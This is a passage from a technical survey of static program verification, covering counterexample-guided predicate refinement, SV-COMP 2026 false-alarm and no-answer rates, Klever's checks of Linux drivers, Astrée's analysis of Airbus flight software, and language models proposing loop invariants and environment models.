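The first false path skips both loops and enters the error branch. Replaying it shows that it is impossible because y starts at 0, and the checker adds the predicates x = 0 and y = 0.

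The second false path goes round each loop once. After one pass through the first loop, the model records only that neither variable is 0. It therefore allows x = 1 and y = 7, which the second loop would lower to 0 and 6. Replaying the path shows that both variables were 1, so the checker starts tracking whether x = 1 and y = 1.

Now the model is exact for one pass, but after two passes it records only that neither variable is 0 or 1. The third false path goes through each loop twice, and the checker adds the predicates x = 2 and y = 2. Each refinement removes one false path and leaves a longer one, as single cuts did on the endless line of cells.

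Adding the predicate x = y to those from the first round finishes the proof at once. The predicate is true at the start, and each loop preserves it as long as the checker treats the two assignments in the loop as one block. When the second loop ends with x at 0, y must also be 0. A statement like this, which is true every time the program returns to the top of a loop, is called a loop invariant. The checker could have found x = y in the second round, since "x is 1 and y is 1" implies it, but it kept the particular numbers instead.

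### What the theory guarantees

Whether a C program can reach an error is undecidable, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes give up or run forever. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002), in *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, point out that this is a problem only for correct programs. If a program can reach the error, it does so along some finite path, and it is easy to make a checker try longer and longer paths until it finds one. With unlimited time, only checks of safe programs would stay unresolved. This supports the SLAM team's decision to count unresolved results with false alarms, though real time limits also cut off searches for real errors.

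Henzinger and colleagues proved that a narrower question is also undecidable: no program can determine, in every case, whether any finite set of predicates would prove a given program safe. A checker on its fiftieth refinement therefore has no general way to determine whether to continue.

Refinement always ends on a finite model, as the first section explained. Henzinger and colleagues extended this guarantee to infinite systems that meet two conditions. The first is that the states fall into finitely many classes, where all the states in a class allow exactly the same sequences of steps. The second is that the checker's descriptions of the states it has reached cannot keep growing forever. Timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks, meet the first condition. The two-loop program fails it because the second loop runs three times if x is 3 when the loop begins and four times if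 x is 4, so every value of x needs its own class.

The NP-hardness result of Clarke and colleagues is a less serious obstacle, since it makes the best refinement slow to compute but cannot make the loop run forever.

Ball, Podelski and Rajamani tried another kind of guarantee by comparing refinement with widening, a method that drops conditions from its description of the reachable states. For example, widening might replace "x is between 0 and n" with "x is at least 0", which covers every later pass through a loop. Its success depends on which conditions it drops and when. In the comparison, an oracle, an imaginary adviser that always guesses right, makes these choices.

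They proved that if widening with the oracle can prove a program safe by working backwards from the error, then refinement that works backwards can prove it safe without the oracle. They call this relative completeness. The theorem assumes very little about the theorem prover, but it requires the refinement to keep predicates from conditions that contradict each other, and tools normally discard those predicates.

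The direction of refinement can determine whether the analysis finishes. In one example, a loop that counts x upwards forever comes before two contradictory tests on y. Forward refinement adds x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never gets past the loop. Backward refinement uses the tests on y and finishes in four rounds.

For the two-loop program, however, this theorem guarantees nothing. Dropping conditions cannot create a relation like x = y, so widening fails even with the oracle, and refinement is only sure to match it. Ball, Podelski and Rajamani mention these same two loops in a footnote, as a case where refinement can beat widening. It does so only if another branch of the program happens to supply the predicates x = y and x = y + 1. (The second is for the moment between the two assignments.)

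### Holding back the constants

Jhala and McMillan (2006), in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, found a way to make the checker generalise. They wanted a method that is certain to find enough predicates whenever some finite set would suffice. Listing all possible predicates and adding them one at a time would guarantee this, but it is useless in practice because checking the model would take far too much computation long before the right predicates turned up.

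Their method limits the numbers that may appear in an interpolant. The limit starts at 0. In the two-loop program, the checker then cannot refute the second false path with the fact that x and y are both 1, because 1 is over the limit. It can still express that x equals y, which completes the proof. If some path has no refutation within the limit, the checker raises the limit to 1, then to 2, and so on.

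This process ends if a proof exists. Only finitely many predicates fit within each limit, so the checker cannot keep learning new ones without raising it. All the proof's predicates fit within some limit, so the checker never needs to go beyond that limit.

The guarantee assumes that a proof exists that does not need "for every". A program that fills an array with zeros and then checks it usually needs an invariant such as "every element before position i is zero", which ordinary predicate abstraction cannot build. The guarantee also assumes that the prover always finds a refutation within the limit if one exists. Jhala and McMillan's prover did this for fractions but not for whole numbers, which programs use for counters. They added two simple rules that seemed enough in most practical cases.

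Jhala and McMillan tested the method on 13 small C programs, most of which fill, copy or join arrays and strings. BLAST with ordinary interpolation proved 8 and diverged on the other 5. With the limit it proved 12, each in under 30 seconds. The remaining program timed out because its proof needs the constant 200, and the limit rises only one step at a time. Two other checkers, SatAbs and Magic, proved none of the 13, and Magic reported false errors in three. The programs were written to need invariants about loop counters, so the results show that the method can prevent divergence but give little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary code.

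Finding a refutation within an exact limit is slow for many of the theories that verifiers use. Terauchi and Unno (2015) showed in *Relaxed Stratification* that a checker can loosen the limit and still keep the guarantee.

### Wrong answers and missing answers in SV-COMP 2026

The annual competition SV-COMP tests current verifiers on a large public set of programs. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, report results on 36,402 tasks in C. Each task has a program, a property and the expected verdict. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

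The table shows the three medallists in the overall C ranking. UAutomizer, from Freiburg, and CPAchecker both use CEGAR and interpolation alongside other methods. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the others, and includes timeouts, crashes and answers without valid supporting evidence.

| Verifier | Correct and confirmed | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No usable answer |
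|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 | 19,106 (52%) |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 | 13,836 (38%) |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 | 19,892 (55%) |

False alarms have almost disappeared from these results, and missing answers are thousands of times as common. CPAchecker raised just over 8,100 alarms, of which 4 were false (about 0.05%). UAutomizer raised 5,440, of which 7 were false (0.13%).

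The same is true of the largest category, in which tools check whether a program can reach a given function. It has 11,308 safe programs and 3,067 unsafe ones, according to the SV-COMP (2026) results page. CPAchecker won the category with 2 false alarms, but 41% of its checks produced no usable answer. Loops are still hard. In the loops sub-category, the best score was 982 out of a possible 1,319, and CPAchecker scored 793.

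The scoring rules encourage this pattern. A verifier earns 1 point for a correct alarm and loses 16 for a false one. It earns 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a wrong one. Either way, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds 16 in 17, or about 94%. When an alarm is doubtful, a verifier scores better on average by giving no answer, as SLAM2 often did.

Infer, a bug finder from Facebook, was built for a different purpose, and the organisers ran it without its developers' support. It scored −131,447 in the reachability category, where CPAchecker scored 12,866. In one sub-category, where all 6,789 programs are safe, Infer scored −104,028. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised false alarms on at least 6,502 of those programs, or about 96%.

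The medallists' results are probably better than they would be in everyday use. In a training phase before the final run, the organisers run each tool on the tasks and send the teams the results, so the teams can fix bugs and resubmit. The expected verdict also applies to the program as written, including any code that models its environment. Wrong environment models cause many of the false alarms on real Linux drivers, but the competition doesn't count such alarms as errors.

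### How validators replay an alarm

For most tasks, a correct verdict earns points only if the verifier supplies evidence that an independent program, called a validator, can confirm. The evidence for an alarm is a violation witness, a file that describes the path to the error. The organisers pass it to every suitable validator. Each one confirms it, rejects it or fails to decide, and one confirmation is enough. A validator has 90 seconds of processor time for an alarm, a tenth of the verifier's limit.

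This makes the replay step of CEGAR independent of the tool that raised the alarm, so a bug in the tool's own replay is less likely to go unnoticed. It also means verifiers get no credit for some correct answers. UAutomizer raised 569 correct alarms that no validator confirmed, about one in ten of its correct alarms.

Validators make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting true alarms. On 32,303 violation witnesses in the newer file formats, the best validator, Witch, judged 19,229 correctly, wrongly rejected 24 and wrongly confirmed none. CPAchecker's validator judged 23,916 correctly, wrongly rejected 131 and wrongly confirmed 8. For many witnesses, a vote among validators decides which judgement counts as correct. At least two validators must give a verdict, and at least 75% of them must agree. Beyer and Strejček therefore warn that the error counts are not completely objective.

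Proofs can also come with evidence, mainly loop invariants. Validators get five minutes to check this evidence, down from 15 the year before. The organisers hope the shorter limit will lead verifiers to produce evidence that is easy to check. The competition has no working format for such evidence for programs with arrays, floating-point numbers or complicated memory structures, so it accepts a proof for these programs whenever the verdict is right.

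### Language models that propose the invariant

Checking an invariant is much easier than finding one, and the check works the same way wherever the invariant came from. Finding invariants is therefore a good job for a language model, whose guesses are often right but come with no guarantee.

The check requires that the invariant hold when the loop begins, that one pass through the loop preserve it, and that it imply the claim when the loop ends. A solver looks for variable values that violate any of these conditions. For the second of the two loops above, the guess "y is 0" fails at the start, because the first loop may have raised y. The guess "x is at least 0" meets the first two conditions but doesn't constrain y, so it fails the third. The guess "x equals y" meets all three. The solver rejects bad guesses, so they waste some time but lead to neither a false proof nor a false alarm.

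LEMUR, an early system of this kind, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and solved 107 of the 133 problems in the Code2Inv benchmark. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combined newer reasoning models with a solver and solved all 133. Code2Inv had been public for years by then, so some of its problems may have been in the models' training data.

*Quokka* (2025) uses a harder test, with 866 problems from SV-COMP, and measures whether the proposed invariants make existing verifiers faster. Some earlier work evaluated a model's invariants by comparing them with those of Daikon, a tool whose invariants may be wrong. Quokka instead uses a verifier to check each proposal. It also distinguishes invariants that are merely true from those strong enough to help, since a true but weak one like "x is at least 0" leaves the verifier with as much work as before.

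## Klever on Linux drivers: false alarms from a wrong model of the surroundings

CPAchecker's alarms were almost never false in the 2026 competition, but most were false in tests on real Linux drivers. One reason is that a driver works only inside the Linux kernel and, unlike a competition program, comes without a model of its environment. Klever, a system from the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS) in Moscow, generates a model of the kernel, attaches it to the driver and passes the result to CPAchecker. Its developers have sorted hundreds of false alarms by cause, so errors in the kernel model can be compared with those in the abstraction.

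### What the environment model must supply

The Linux kernel has about 27 million lines of code, far too many for CPAchecker to analyse as one program. Most drivers are modules, separate pieces that the kernel can load when it needs them, and the median module has only 500 lines. Klever therefore checks each module alone. Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov (2023) explain in *Klever* that this saves computing power but adds work for people, who must describe the surroundings each module has been cut off from.

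A module has no main procedure, so the model must call its functions in a realistic order. Zakharov, Mandrykin and colleagues (2015) describe this order for a USB driver in their paper on Linux Driver Verification, Klever's predecessor. The kernel first calls the module's initialisation function, which may fail. If it succeeds and someone plugs in a device, the kernel calls a "probe" function, which sets the device up or returns an error. The kernel can disconnect the device only after a successful probe, and it calls an exit function before unloading the module. If the model allowed a disconnection without a probe, the driver might release memory it had never received, and the checker would report an error that cannot happen.

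Klever's model also needs stand-ins for the kernel functions that the module calls, as Static Driver Verifier's model of Windows does. Its stand-in for `kmalloc`, which allocates memory, can return either a valid address or a null pointer (an address that points to nothing).

Finally, the model must supply the data that the kernel would have prepared. Kernel structures contain pointers to other structures, which contain more pointers, and writing them all out would take far too long. Vasilyev (2018), in *Static verification for memory safety of Linux kernel drivers*, extended CPAchecker to create such a structure when the driver first uses it and to assume that the pointers in it are valid. This avoids many false alarms, but the checker would miss the bug in a driver that doesn't check a field the kernel sometimes leaves empty.

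### How a missing function causes a false alarm

Suppose a driver gets a buffer from a function in another module:

```
buf = NULL;
err = get_buffer(&buf);
if (err) return err;
buf->count = 0;
```

The real `get_buffer` either stores a valid address in `buf` and returns 0, or returns an error code. If its code is missing, a checker may model it as returning any number and leaving `buf` unchanged. On the path where it returns 0, `buf` is still null, so the driver writes through a null pointer and the checker raises a false alarm.

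As with other errors in the environment model, refinement cannot remove this alarm. Someone has to add the missing code or a short model of it:

```
int get_buffer(struct buffer **p) {
    if (?) return ERROR_CODE;
    *p = valid_buffer();
    return 0;
}
```

As before, the question mark stands for a condition that can be true or false. Without the line that returns an error, the model would still remove the false alarm, but it would also hide any bug in how the driver handles a failure.

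### Results on Linux 5.5 and 5.12-rc3

Zakharov and colleagues ran Klever on about 2,000 modules from Linux 5.5 (January 2020) and on a similar set from 5.12-rc3, a test version from March 2021. They had tuned the models for Linux 5.5 and left them unchanged for the later version. Each module had one check for memory safety errors, such as null pointers and buffer overflows, and 17 checks of rules for calling the kernel. CPAchecker had five minutes of processor time per check. The researchers judged the alarms by hand and warn that they may have made mistakes.

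| | Memory safety, 5.5 | Memory safety, 5.12-rc3 | Interface rules, 5.5 | Interface rules, 5.12-rc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 2,059 | 2,141 | 35,003 | 36,397 |
| Proved safe | 910 (44%) | 901 (42%) | 29,033 (83%) | 29,319 (81%) |
| Unresolved | 869 (42%) | 962 (45%) | 5,885 (17%) | 6,968 (19%) |
| Alarms | 280 | 278 | 85 | 110 |
| False share of alarms | 246 (88%) | 253 (91%) | 55 (65%) | 77 (70%) |

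On Linux 5.5, 88% of Klever's memory-safety alarms and 65% of its interface-rule alarms were false. Among checks that ended in either a proof or a false alarm, 21% were false alarms for memory safety (246 of 1,156), but only 0.2% were for the interface rules (55 of 29,088). Most interface-rule alarms were still false because real violations of those rules were even rarer.

Most of the unresolved memory-safety checks ran out of time. For the interface rules, 90% of the unresolved checks had causes outside CPAchecker, such as failures in other parts of Klever. More time would probably not have helped much. When Zakharov and colleagues tripled the time limit for one rule, they added five proofs and one alarm to the about 3,300 proofs and 14 alarms they already had, while CPAchecker's total processor time rose from 15 to 25 hours.

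Klever's *Tutorial* warns that a "safe" verdict does not mean the program is correct, since the checker may not have analysed all of it. On Linux 5.5, the analysis reached only 38% of the lines in these modules, largely because some types of driver had no models. Events in a real kernel can also overlap, but the models for these checks run them one after another because existing checkers could not handle the parallel version.

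### How many false alarms better abstraction could remove

Vasilyev classified 827 memory-safety alarms from two earlier versions of Linux and found 78 real bugs. On Linux 4.11.6, 512 of the alarms were false. Imprecise environment models caused 258 of these, for example by initialising a driver or cleaning up after it incorrectly. Missing functions caused another 139. These two causes account for 78% of the false alarms, and no improvement to the abstraction would have removed those alarms.

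Better abstraction might have removed the 83 alarms for which CPAchecker needed better predicates. Drivers often use bitwise AND to keep an array index within bounds. For instance, `x & 7` is at most 7 for any non-negative `x`. If the checker cannot derive this bound, it reports a possible access beyond the end of the array. Another 13 alarms arose because the memory analysis sometimes lost values when it merged two states. Together, these two groups make up 96 alarms, or 19% of the total. Including 9 cases in which the analysis assumed too small a size for a block of memory raises the share to 21%.

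Klever raised 237 false alarms on Linux 4.16.10. Environment models caused 96 of them, missing functions 58, inadequate predicates 43, and the memory analysis 32. Better abstraction could have removed the last two groups, which make up 75 alarms, or 32% (33% if three more alarms caused by assumed memory sizes are included). These shares are upper limits because an alarm may have a second cause. After fixing one cause, Zakharov and colleagues often found that the check needed a model of another function or raised a false alarm because of imprecise analysis.

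The next table combines Vasilyev's counts with those from the 2015 and 2023 papers. It groups absent functions under the environment and assumed memory sizes under the checker's analysis.

| Linux version and check | False alarms | Environment | Rules | Checker's analysis | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12-rc1, three interface rules | 195 | 112 (57%) | 27 (14%) | 56 (29%) | 0 |
| 4.11.6, memory safety | 512 | 397 (78%) | 0 | 105 (21%) | 10 (2%) |
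| 4.16.10, memory safety | 237 | 154 (65%) | 0 | 78 (33%) | 5 (2%) |
| 5.5, memory safety | 246 | 123 (50%) | 0 | 114 (46%) | 9 (4%) |
| 5.5, 17 interface rules | 55 | 20 (36%) | 22 (40%) | 11 (20%) | 2 (4%) |

Inaccurate environment models were the largest cause of false alarms in every memory safety evaluation, but their share fell from 78% to 50%. Better models may explain part of this, though the selection of modules and the time limits also changed. The checker caused 46% of the false alarms on Linux 5.5, but not all of these came from abstraction. About a fifth of them arose because CPAchecker did not support two C attributes that control how data is laid out in memory.

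Wrong environment models also make tools miss bugs. In 2015, Zakharov and colleagues tested their tools on 34 modules with known violations. BLAST found 16 and missed 18. Ten of the misses came from missing source code or an inaccurate environment model. In *Verification of Operating System Monolithic Kernels without Extensions*, Novikov and Zakharov looked for eight known faults in core parts of the kernel and found four, after slight adjustments. Finding one of the other four required an environment model that nobody had written.

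A newer tool, DrvHorn, has the opposite pattern. In *Automatic Detection of Reference Counting Bugs in Linux Kernel Drivers*, Hattori, Kobayashi and Sakayori (2026) check only that a driver whose initialisation fails gives back every reference it took to a kernel object. This property is narrow enough that they could model the relevant kernel functions by hand, and the model was good enough that abstraction became the main problem. DrvHorn reported bugs in 777 of 3,387 drivers and ran out of time on 807. Of the 777 reports, 232 (30%) were false. Coarse pointer analysis caused 205 of these, and the step that strips out irrelevant code caused the other 27.

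### The cost of models and rules

Klever's environment models for Linux take up about 20,000 lines in a special-purpose language and 1,500 lines of C. Its 34 rule specifications add 5,400 lines. A typical new specification takes an expert about a week and a novice about a month. The easiest improvements in coverage have probably already been made, since more than 80% of the functions that drivers offer for the kernel to call belong to the 100 most common types. Zakharov and colleagues estimate that covering much more code would take considerably more effort than they have already spent.

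The models also go out of date, because Linux, unlike Windows, does not keep its driver interface stable. By version 5.12-rc3, modules had started to use kernel functions that Klever did not yet model. False interface-rule alarms caused by errors in the environment model rose from 20 to 42.

Language models may reduce this work by writing a small environment model for each alarm. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, EVIDENT, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. A language model writes a short C program that sets up the relevant part of a driver, and a conventional analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then determines whether the reported error can occur in that program.

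The language model can hide a real bug by making the environment too narrow. In one Android sound driver, the code checks that a 64-bit number is no greater than 16, copies it into a 32-bit variable and uses the result as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The check allows negative numbers. The value −(2³² − 17) passes and becomes 17 when the computer drops the upper 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array. If the language model assumes that the input lies between 0 and 16, which is reasonable in normal use, the analyser correctly proves that the small program is safe but misses the bug in the driver.

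EVIDENT therefore lets relevant numeric inputs take any value their type allows, and checks that the small program covers the steps in the original alarm. On 200 alarms from Android drivers, it removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false ones, depending on the language model, and kept all 40 that pointed to real bugs. When the language models made the final decision instead, each dismissed some real bugs. With GPT-5.5, this approach removed more false alarms than EVIDENT but dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. EVIDENT checks for common mistakes but does not prove that the small program includes every dangerous run, so it could also dismiss a real bug.

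### Reusing an expert's verdict

Because Linux changes so often, Klever may raise nearly the same false alarm about a module in version after version. An expert can attach a mark to an alarm that records whether it is a real bug or a false alarm and, if false, why. When a later alarm has a similar error path, Klever applies the mark automatically. Its predecessor did this by default if both paths ended in the same stack of function calls.

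Gratinskiy, Novikov and Zakharov (2020), in *Expert Assessment of Verification Tool Results*, tested the marks by repeating the memory-safety check of all Linux 5.5 modules on a new installation and importing the marks from an old one. Most of the alarms received a mark automatically. The test was easy because the kernel was the same. Marks can also stop matching when the models change, as happened to one of the old marks in their example.

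Similar error paths can have different causes, so Klever can attach a false-alarm mark to a real bug. Its tutorial therefore tells experts to inspect automatic matches and confirm or reject them. This is quicker than analyzing every alarm from scratch, but people still have to look at the alarms. *Evaluating Key Elements of Error Traces in Static Software Verification* (Mordan and Mutilin, 2025) calls manual analysis a critical bottleneck, even though better methods and cloud computing have made the automatic part much faster.

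### Why the project considered the review worthwhile

The Linux 5.5 review found 64 faults among 365 alarms, or about one in six. Vasilyev's yield was lower, at about one in eleven. Neither paper reports how many hours the review took.

One of Vasilyev's bugs was in a Samsung sound driver. Some of the devices it supports have no second audio channel, and for these the probe function leaves the pointer to that channel null. The function that removes the driver uses the pointer without checking it. The error occurs only if someone loads the driver for one of these devices and later removes it. To find it, the checker needed a model that called the two functions in that order.

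Zakharov and colleagues argue that the effort is worthwhile because other methods would struggle to find many of these faults. Of the 64 faults found in Linux 5.5, 41 were in error-handling code that rarely runs, and 52 required a complicated interaction with the environment. By May 2021, kernel developers had fixed 20 of them after the team's reports, and 14 of the fixes also went into older versions that were still supported. The developers rejected a few other patches because the situations could not arise in practice, so the expert reviewers had also missed some false alarms.

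Kernel developers have acknowledged more than 400 errors that Klever found, according to *Klever*, ISP RAS's page on the system. Students and participants in Google's Summer of Code programme reported many of them. But in 2015 the team's tools were already finding more bugs than it could analyse and report, and when the 2023 paper appeared, some of the faults found in Linux 5.5 were still unreported.

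## Astrée on Airbus flight software: removing false alarms by hand

CEGAR checkers refine their models automatically and sometimes run forever. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot, Bruno Blanchet and colleagues built at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, has no refinement loop, and its analysis always ends. When it raises a false alarm, a person finds the cause and changes the settings or the analyser itself. This reduced false alarms to zero on some flight-control programs of hundreds of thousands of lines.

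The project started informally in December 2001, after Airbus evaluated the existing tools. According to Mauborgne's slides, *ASTRÉE*, Airbus had no formal specifications, could not hire highly educated experts and could not investigate many false alarms. Astrée therefore looks for runtime errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for its variable (an overflow). The C language already defines most of these errors, so nobody has to write rules for them.

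### Programs built to one pattern

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) describes the programs that Astrée was made for. Engineers draw the control laws as block diagrams, and a tool translates most of them into C. Each program sets its variables to starting values, then repeats one loop in which it reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The programs never allocate memory while running, and they rarely use pointers.

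The environment model is tiny. The analyst gives a range for each hardware input and a limit on the number of clock ticks, because flight time is limited. Airbus engineers used a limit of 3.6 million ticks, or ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds. By comparison, Klever's models of the Linux kernel take up about 20,000 lines.

### Widening: the price of always stopping

Astrée's simplest abstraction keeps an interval of possible values for each variable. For a loop, it needs intervals that stay valid however often the loop runs. It starts with the values before the loop, adds those after one pass, then those after two, and stops when another pass adds nothing new. With a counter that rises by 1 on each pass, this would take forever or nearly so. Widening makes the analysis stop by replacing a growing bound with a much larger one. Astrée takes the larger bound from a finite list of thresholds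 that ends in infinity, so each bound can increase only a limited number of times.

Feret (2006) works through an example in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*. A digital filter is code that processes a stream of readings by combining new readings with its own earlier outputs. This one multiplies its last output by 0.999 and adds the difference between the two latest inputs, which lie between −1 and 1. The output starts at 0, so it lies within ±2 after one pass. After two passes, the interval bound is ±3.998. If the thresholds are powers of ten, the analysis then tries and rejects 10, 100 and 1,000. For example, a bound of 1,000 fails because the next output could be as large as 0.999 × 1,000 + 2, or 1,001. The analysis accepts 10,000 because the same calculation gives 9,992, which is within the bound.

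The real output never goes beyond ±2, so the accepted bound is 5,000 times too large. That is harmless if the only danger is overflowing this type of number, whose limit is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. But if the program multiplied the output by 10 and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, Astrée would raise a false alarm.

A CEGAR checker may never finish on the two-loop program from the section on BLAST. An interval analysis with widening stops after a few passes, but it loses information about y and reports an error that cannot happen.

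### A filter that no interval can bound

Feret's second filter multiplies its last output by 1.5, subtracts 0.7 times the output before that, and adds a mix of recent inputs that lies between −1.6 and 1.6. Suppose both earlier outputs are between −M and M. The intervals allow the last output to be M while the one before it is −M, so the new output could be as large as 2.2M + 1.6. This is more than M for any M, so every finite threshold fails, the interval grows to infinity, and Astrée reports a possible overflow.

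The alarm is false because consecutive outputs depend on each other. If each pair of consecutive outputs is a point on a plane, one pass of the filter rotates and squeezes the set of possible points. When the set is a box, a corner always ends up outside the old box, however large the box is. An ellipse of the right shape has no corners to stick out. For this filter, with x as the latest output and y as the one before, the ellipse is:

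x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y² ≤ k²

Feret proves that one pass changes k to at most √0.7 × k + 1.6, or about 0.837k + 1.6. If k is 10, the next value is at most 9.97, so the outputs never leave the ellipse. No output in the ellipse is larger than 23, which matches the bound Feret reports, and the overflow alarm disappears. A finer version lowers the bound to 1.42 by treating the most recent inputs exactly and using the ellipse only for the remainder.

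Blanchet and colleagues found this pattern by reading the parts of the program where the analysis had no information about certain variables. They wrote an abstraction for the general form, and Astrée fills in the coefficients from the code. The proof holds for any coefficients that satisfy two simple inequalities, so it also covers filters that nobody has inspected.

Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005), in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, thought that a refinement loop could not have found the ellipse by itself, because it would have had to invent the ellipse, and the algorithms for computing with it, from a finite series of failed intervals or other simple shapes. Typing in the correct bounds by hand doesn't help either, because the interval analysis cannot show that they still hold after another pass. The number of facts is also an obstacle, since the finished loop invariant for the main 132,000-line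 program contained over 16,000 numerical constants, of which at most 550 appeared in the program's text.

### Tracking relations between variables

Removing other false alarms requires a relation between two variables. Cousot and colleagues give the example of a rate limiter, whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but can change by at most 16 on each pass. If the analysis tracks only intervals, its computed range for the output grows by another 16 on each pass. The real output only moves towards the input, so it can't leave the input's range. To prove this, the analysis has to relate the output to the difference between the input and the previous output.

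Astrée uses octagons, an abstraction that bounds sums and differences of two variables. With them it bounds the output within ±261, which is loose but rules out an overflow. Octagons can also express that x − y is 0, the only relation needed for the two-loop program.

The computing time for an octagon grows with the cube of its number of variables, and the main program has about 10,000 global variables. Astrée therefore groups variables that appear together in the code, about four to a group. It built 2,600 octagons for the main program, but only 400 of them improved the result. The team could run a full analysis at night to find the useful octagons and use only those the next day, which cut the analysis time from 100 minutes to 40.

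### How far the alarms fell

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues report in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* that an early Astrée went through three successive versions to reach zero false alarms on a program of 10,000 lines. When they ran that analyser on the 132,000-line program, it raised 1,200 false alarms.

The team had chosen a program that had run for ten years without a runtime error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis lost precision and repaired the analyser. One repair often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because the error from a single imprecise interval spreads through the code that uses it. By the 2003 paper, 11 alarms were left, or 3 on some versions of the program. In 2005, Cousot and colleagues reported no alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000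 lines, the largest of which took just under 12 hours to analyse.

The table adds Feret's measurements of the filter abstractions and an account by two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*.

| Program | Change | Alarms before | Alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues, 132,000 lines | All repairs up to 2003 | 1,200 | 11 |
| Feret, 70,000 lines | Filter abstractions | 292 | 0 |
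| Feret, 216,000 lines | Filter abstractions | 203 | 0 |
| Feret, 379,000 lines | Filter abstractions | 788 | 0 |
| Feret, 570,000 lines | Filter abstractions | 1,417 | 22 |
| Delmas and Souyris, 200,000 lines | Less frequent widening | 467 | 327 |
| Same program | Separate analysis of cases in one function | 327 | 11 |
| Same program | Work on the last alarms, some of them real | 11 | 0 |

Feret's "before" figures already include octagons and the other general abstractions, so on these programs filters caused nearly all the remaining alarms. Changing three lines of code would have removed the last 22 alarms without affecting what the program does.

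### What the Airbus engineers could do themselves

An Astrée alarm gives a location in the code and the chain of calls that leads there, but no example run to replay. Delmas and Souyris worked backwards from each alarm to find where a variable's range jumped. They then copied the suspect code into a small test program, because each analysis of the whole program took about six hours.

They could not skip any alarms, because a real error can hide others later in the program. After reporting a possible error, Astrée continues only with the values that do not cause it.

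The first 140 alarms to be removed came from a widely used piece of code that made ranges grow by a factor of 200 or more. No existing setting helped. The developers in Paris found that Astrée was widening too often and added an option to make it wait longer.

The engineers fixed the next group of alarms themselves. A function that interpolates between entries in a table divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Suppose the entries are 0, 10 and 20. The lower neighbour can be 0 or 10 and the upper one 10 or 20, so Astrée, using intervals, calculates a difference anywhere between 0 and 20 and warns of a division by zero. If it analyses each position in the table separately, the difference is always 10. The engineers added a directive that makes Astrée do this inside the function and merge the cases afterwards. This removed 316 alarms, including those that had spread from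 the function.

Some of the last 11 alarms were true. In one place, the program checks that two hardware inputs are large enough, then reads them again to divide by their sum, although they may have changed in between. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas conclude that a non-expert from industry can reach zero false alarms. That seems fair for the tuning, but the user needs to know how the analysis works. On this program, the user also needed a new option from the developers.

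### Use since 2003

ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* dates the first complete proof for the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software to November 2003. AbsInt, which sells the commercial version, states in *Fast and sound static analysis* that Airbus France has used Astrée since 2003 on several aircraft series, including the A380. The company also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2020 that Astrée met the institute's criteria for sound analysis. That finding concerns missed errors, not the number of false alarms.

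Astrée's use on the A380 does not imply that it raised no alarms there. Cousot (2007) puts the aircraft's primary flight-control software at a million lines, two and a half times the size of the largest program in the 2005 results.

### How much depended on the family

False alarms rose from zero to 1,200 when the team moved to a larger program, which is good evidence that precision on one program does not carry over to the next, even within a family. The repairs carried over much better, since the filter abstractions removed almost all the alarms on four programs from two generations of software.

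Delmas and Souyris also tried a program at the edge of the family, which reformats data and does little arithmetic. Astrée still raised few false alarms on it. But no adjustment the engineers could make removed one of these alarms, so Astrée's developers had to improve how intervals and octagons exchange information. The engineers warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and conclude that such a tool needs a "one-to-one customer-supplier relationship". Delmas, who coordinated the follow-up project AstréeA, listed new work on process interactions, scheduling and memory as necessary to aim for zero false alarms on programs with several interacting processes.

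In 2008, according to AbsInt, Astrée also proved a C version of the docking software for a European space freighter free of runtime errors. This extends the family beyond Airbus software, but docking software is also control software, so the result doesn't show that the approach works for programs in general.

### What trained networks would need

Many neural networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums and apply one simple function to each result, and researchers have built abstractions for such layers. But knowing how a layer computes, like knowing how C adds and multiplies, does not explain why a particular network's outputs stay within safe limits. For Astrée's approach to work, many networks would have to be safe for the same reason. Experts would have to prove once that this reason guarantees safety, and then have a quick way to check whether it applies to each new set of weights,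 like the two inequalities for a filter's coefficients.

If the network is a policy, the reason must also hold for the loop of policy and physical system. The filter stays bounded because each pass shrinks k by about 16% before adding the new inputs. A policy would need a comparable quantity that its actions keep bounded. *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues) extends the ellipse method to a wider class of linear controllers, but neural networks are generally not linear.

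Retraining would also have to preserve the reason. Otherwise, the experts could have to start over with every new version, a risk Airbus already faced with ordinary edits to its code.

The experts would also need a way to recognise false alarms while building the tool. Blanchet and colleagues had a program with ten years of error-free service, and the Airbus engineers could trace named variables back through a block diagram. A newly trained policy has no service record, and the numbers inside it usually have no names to help an engineer spot a suspiciously wide range.

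## Coverity, Google and Facebook: how people respond to false warnings

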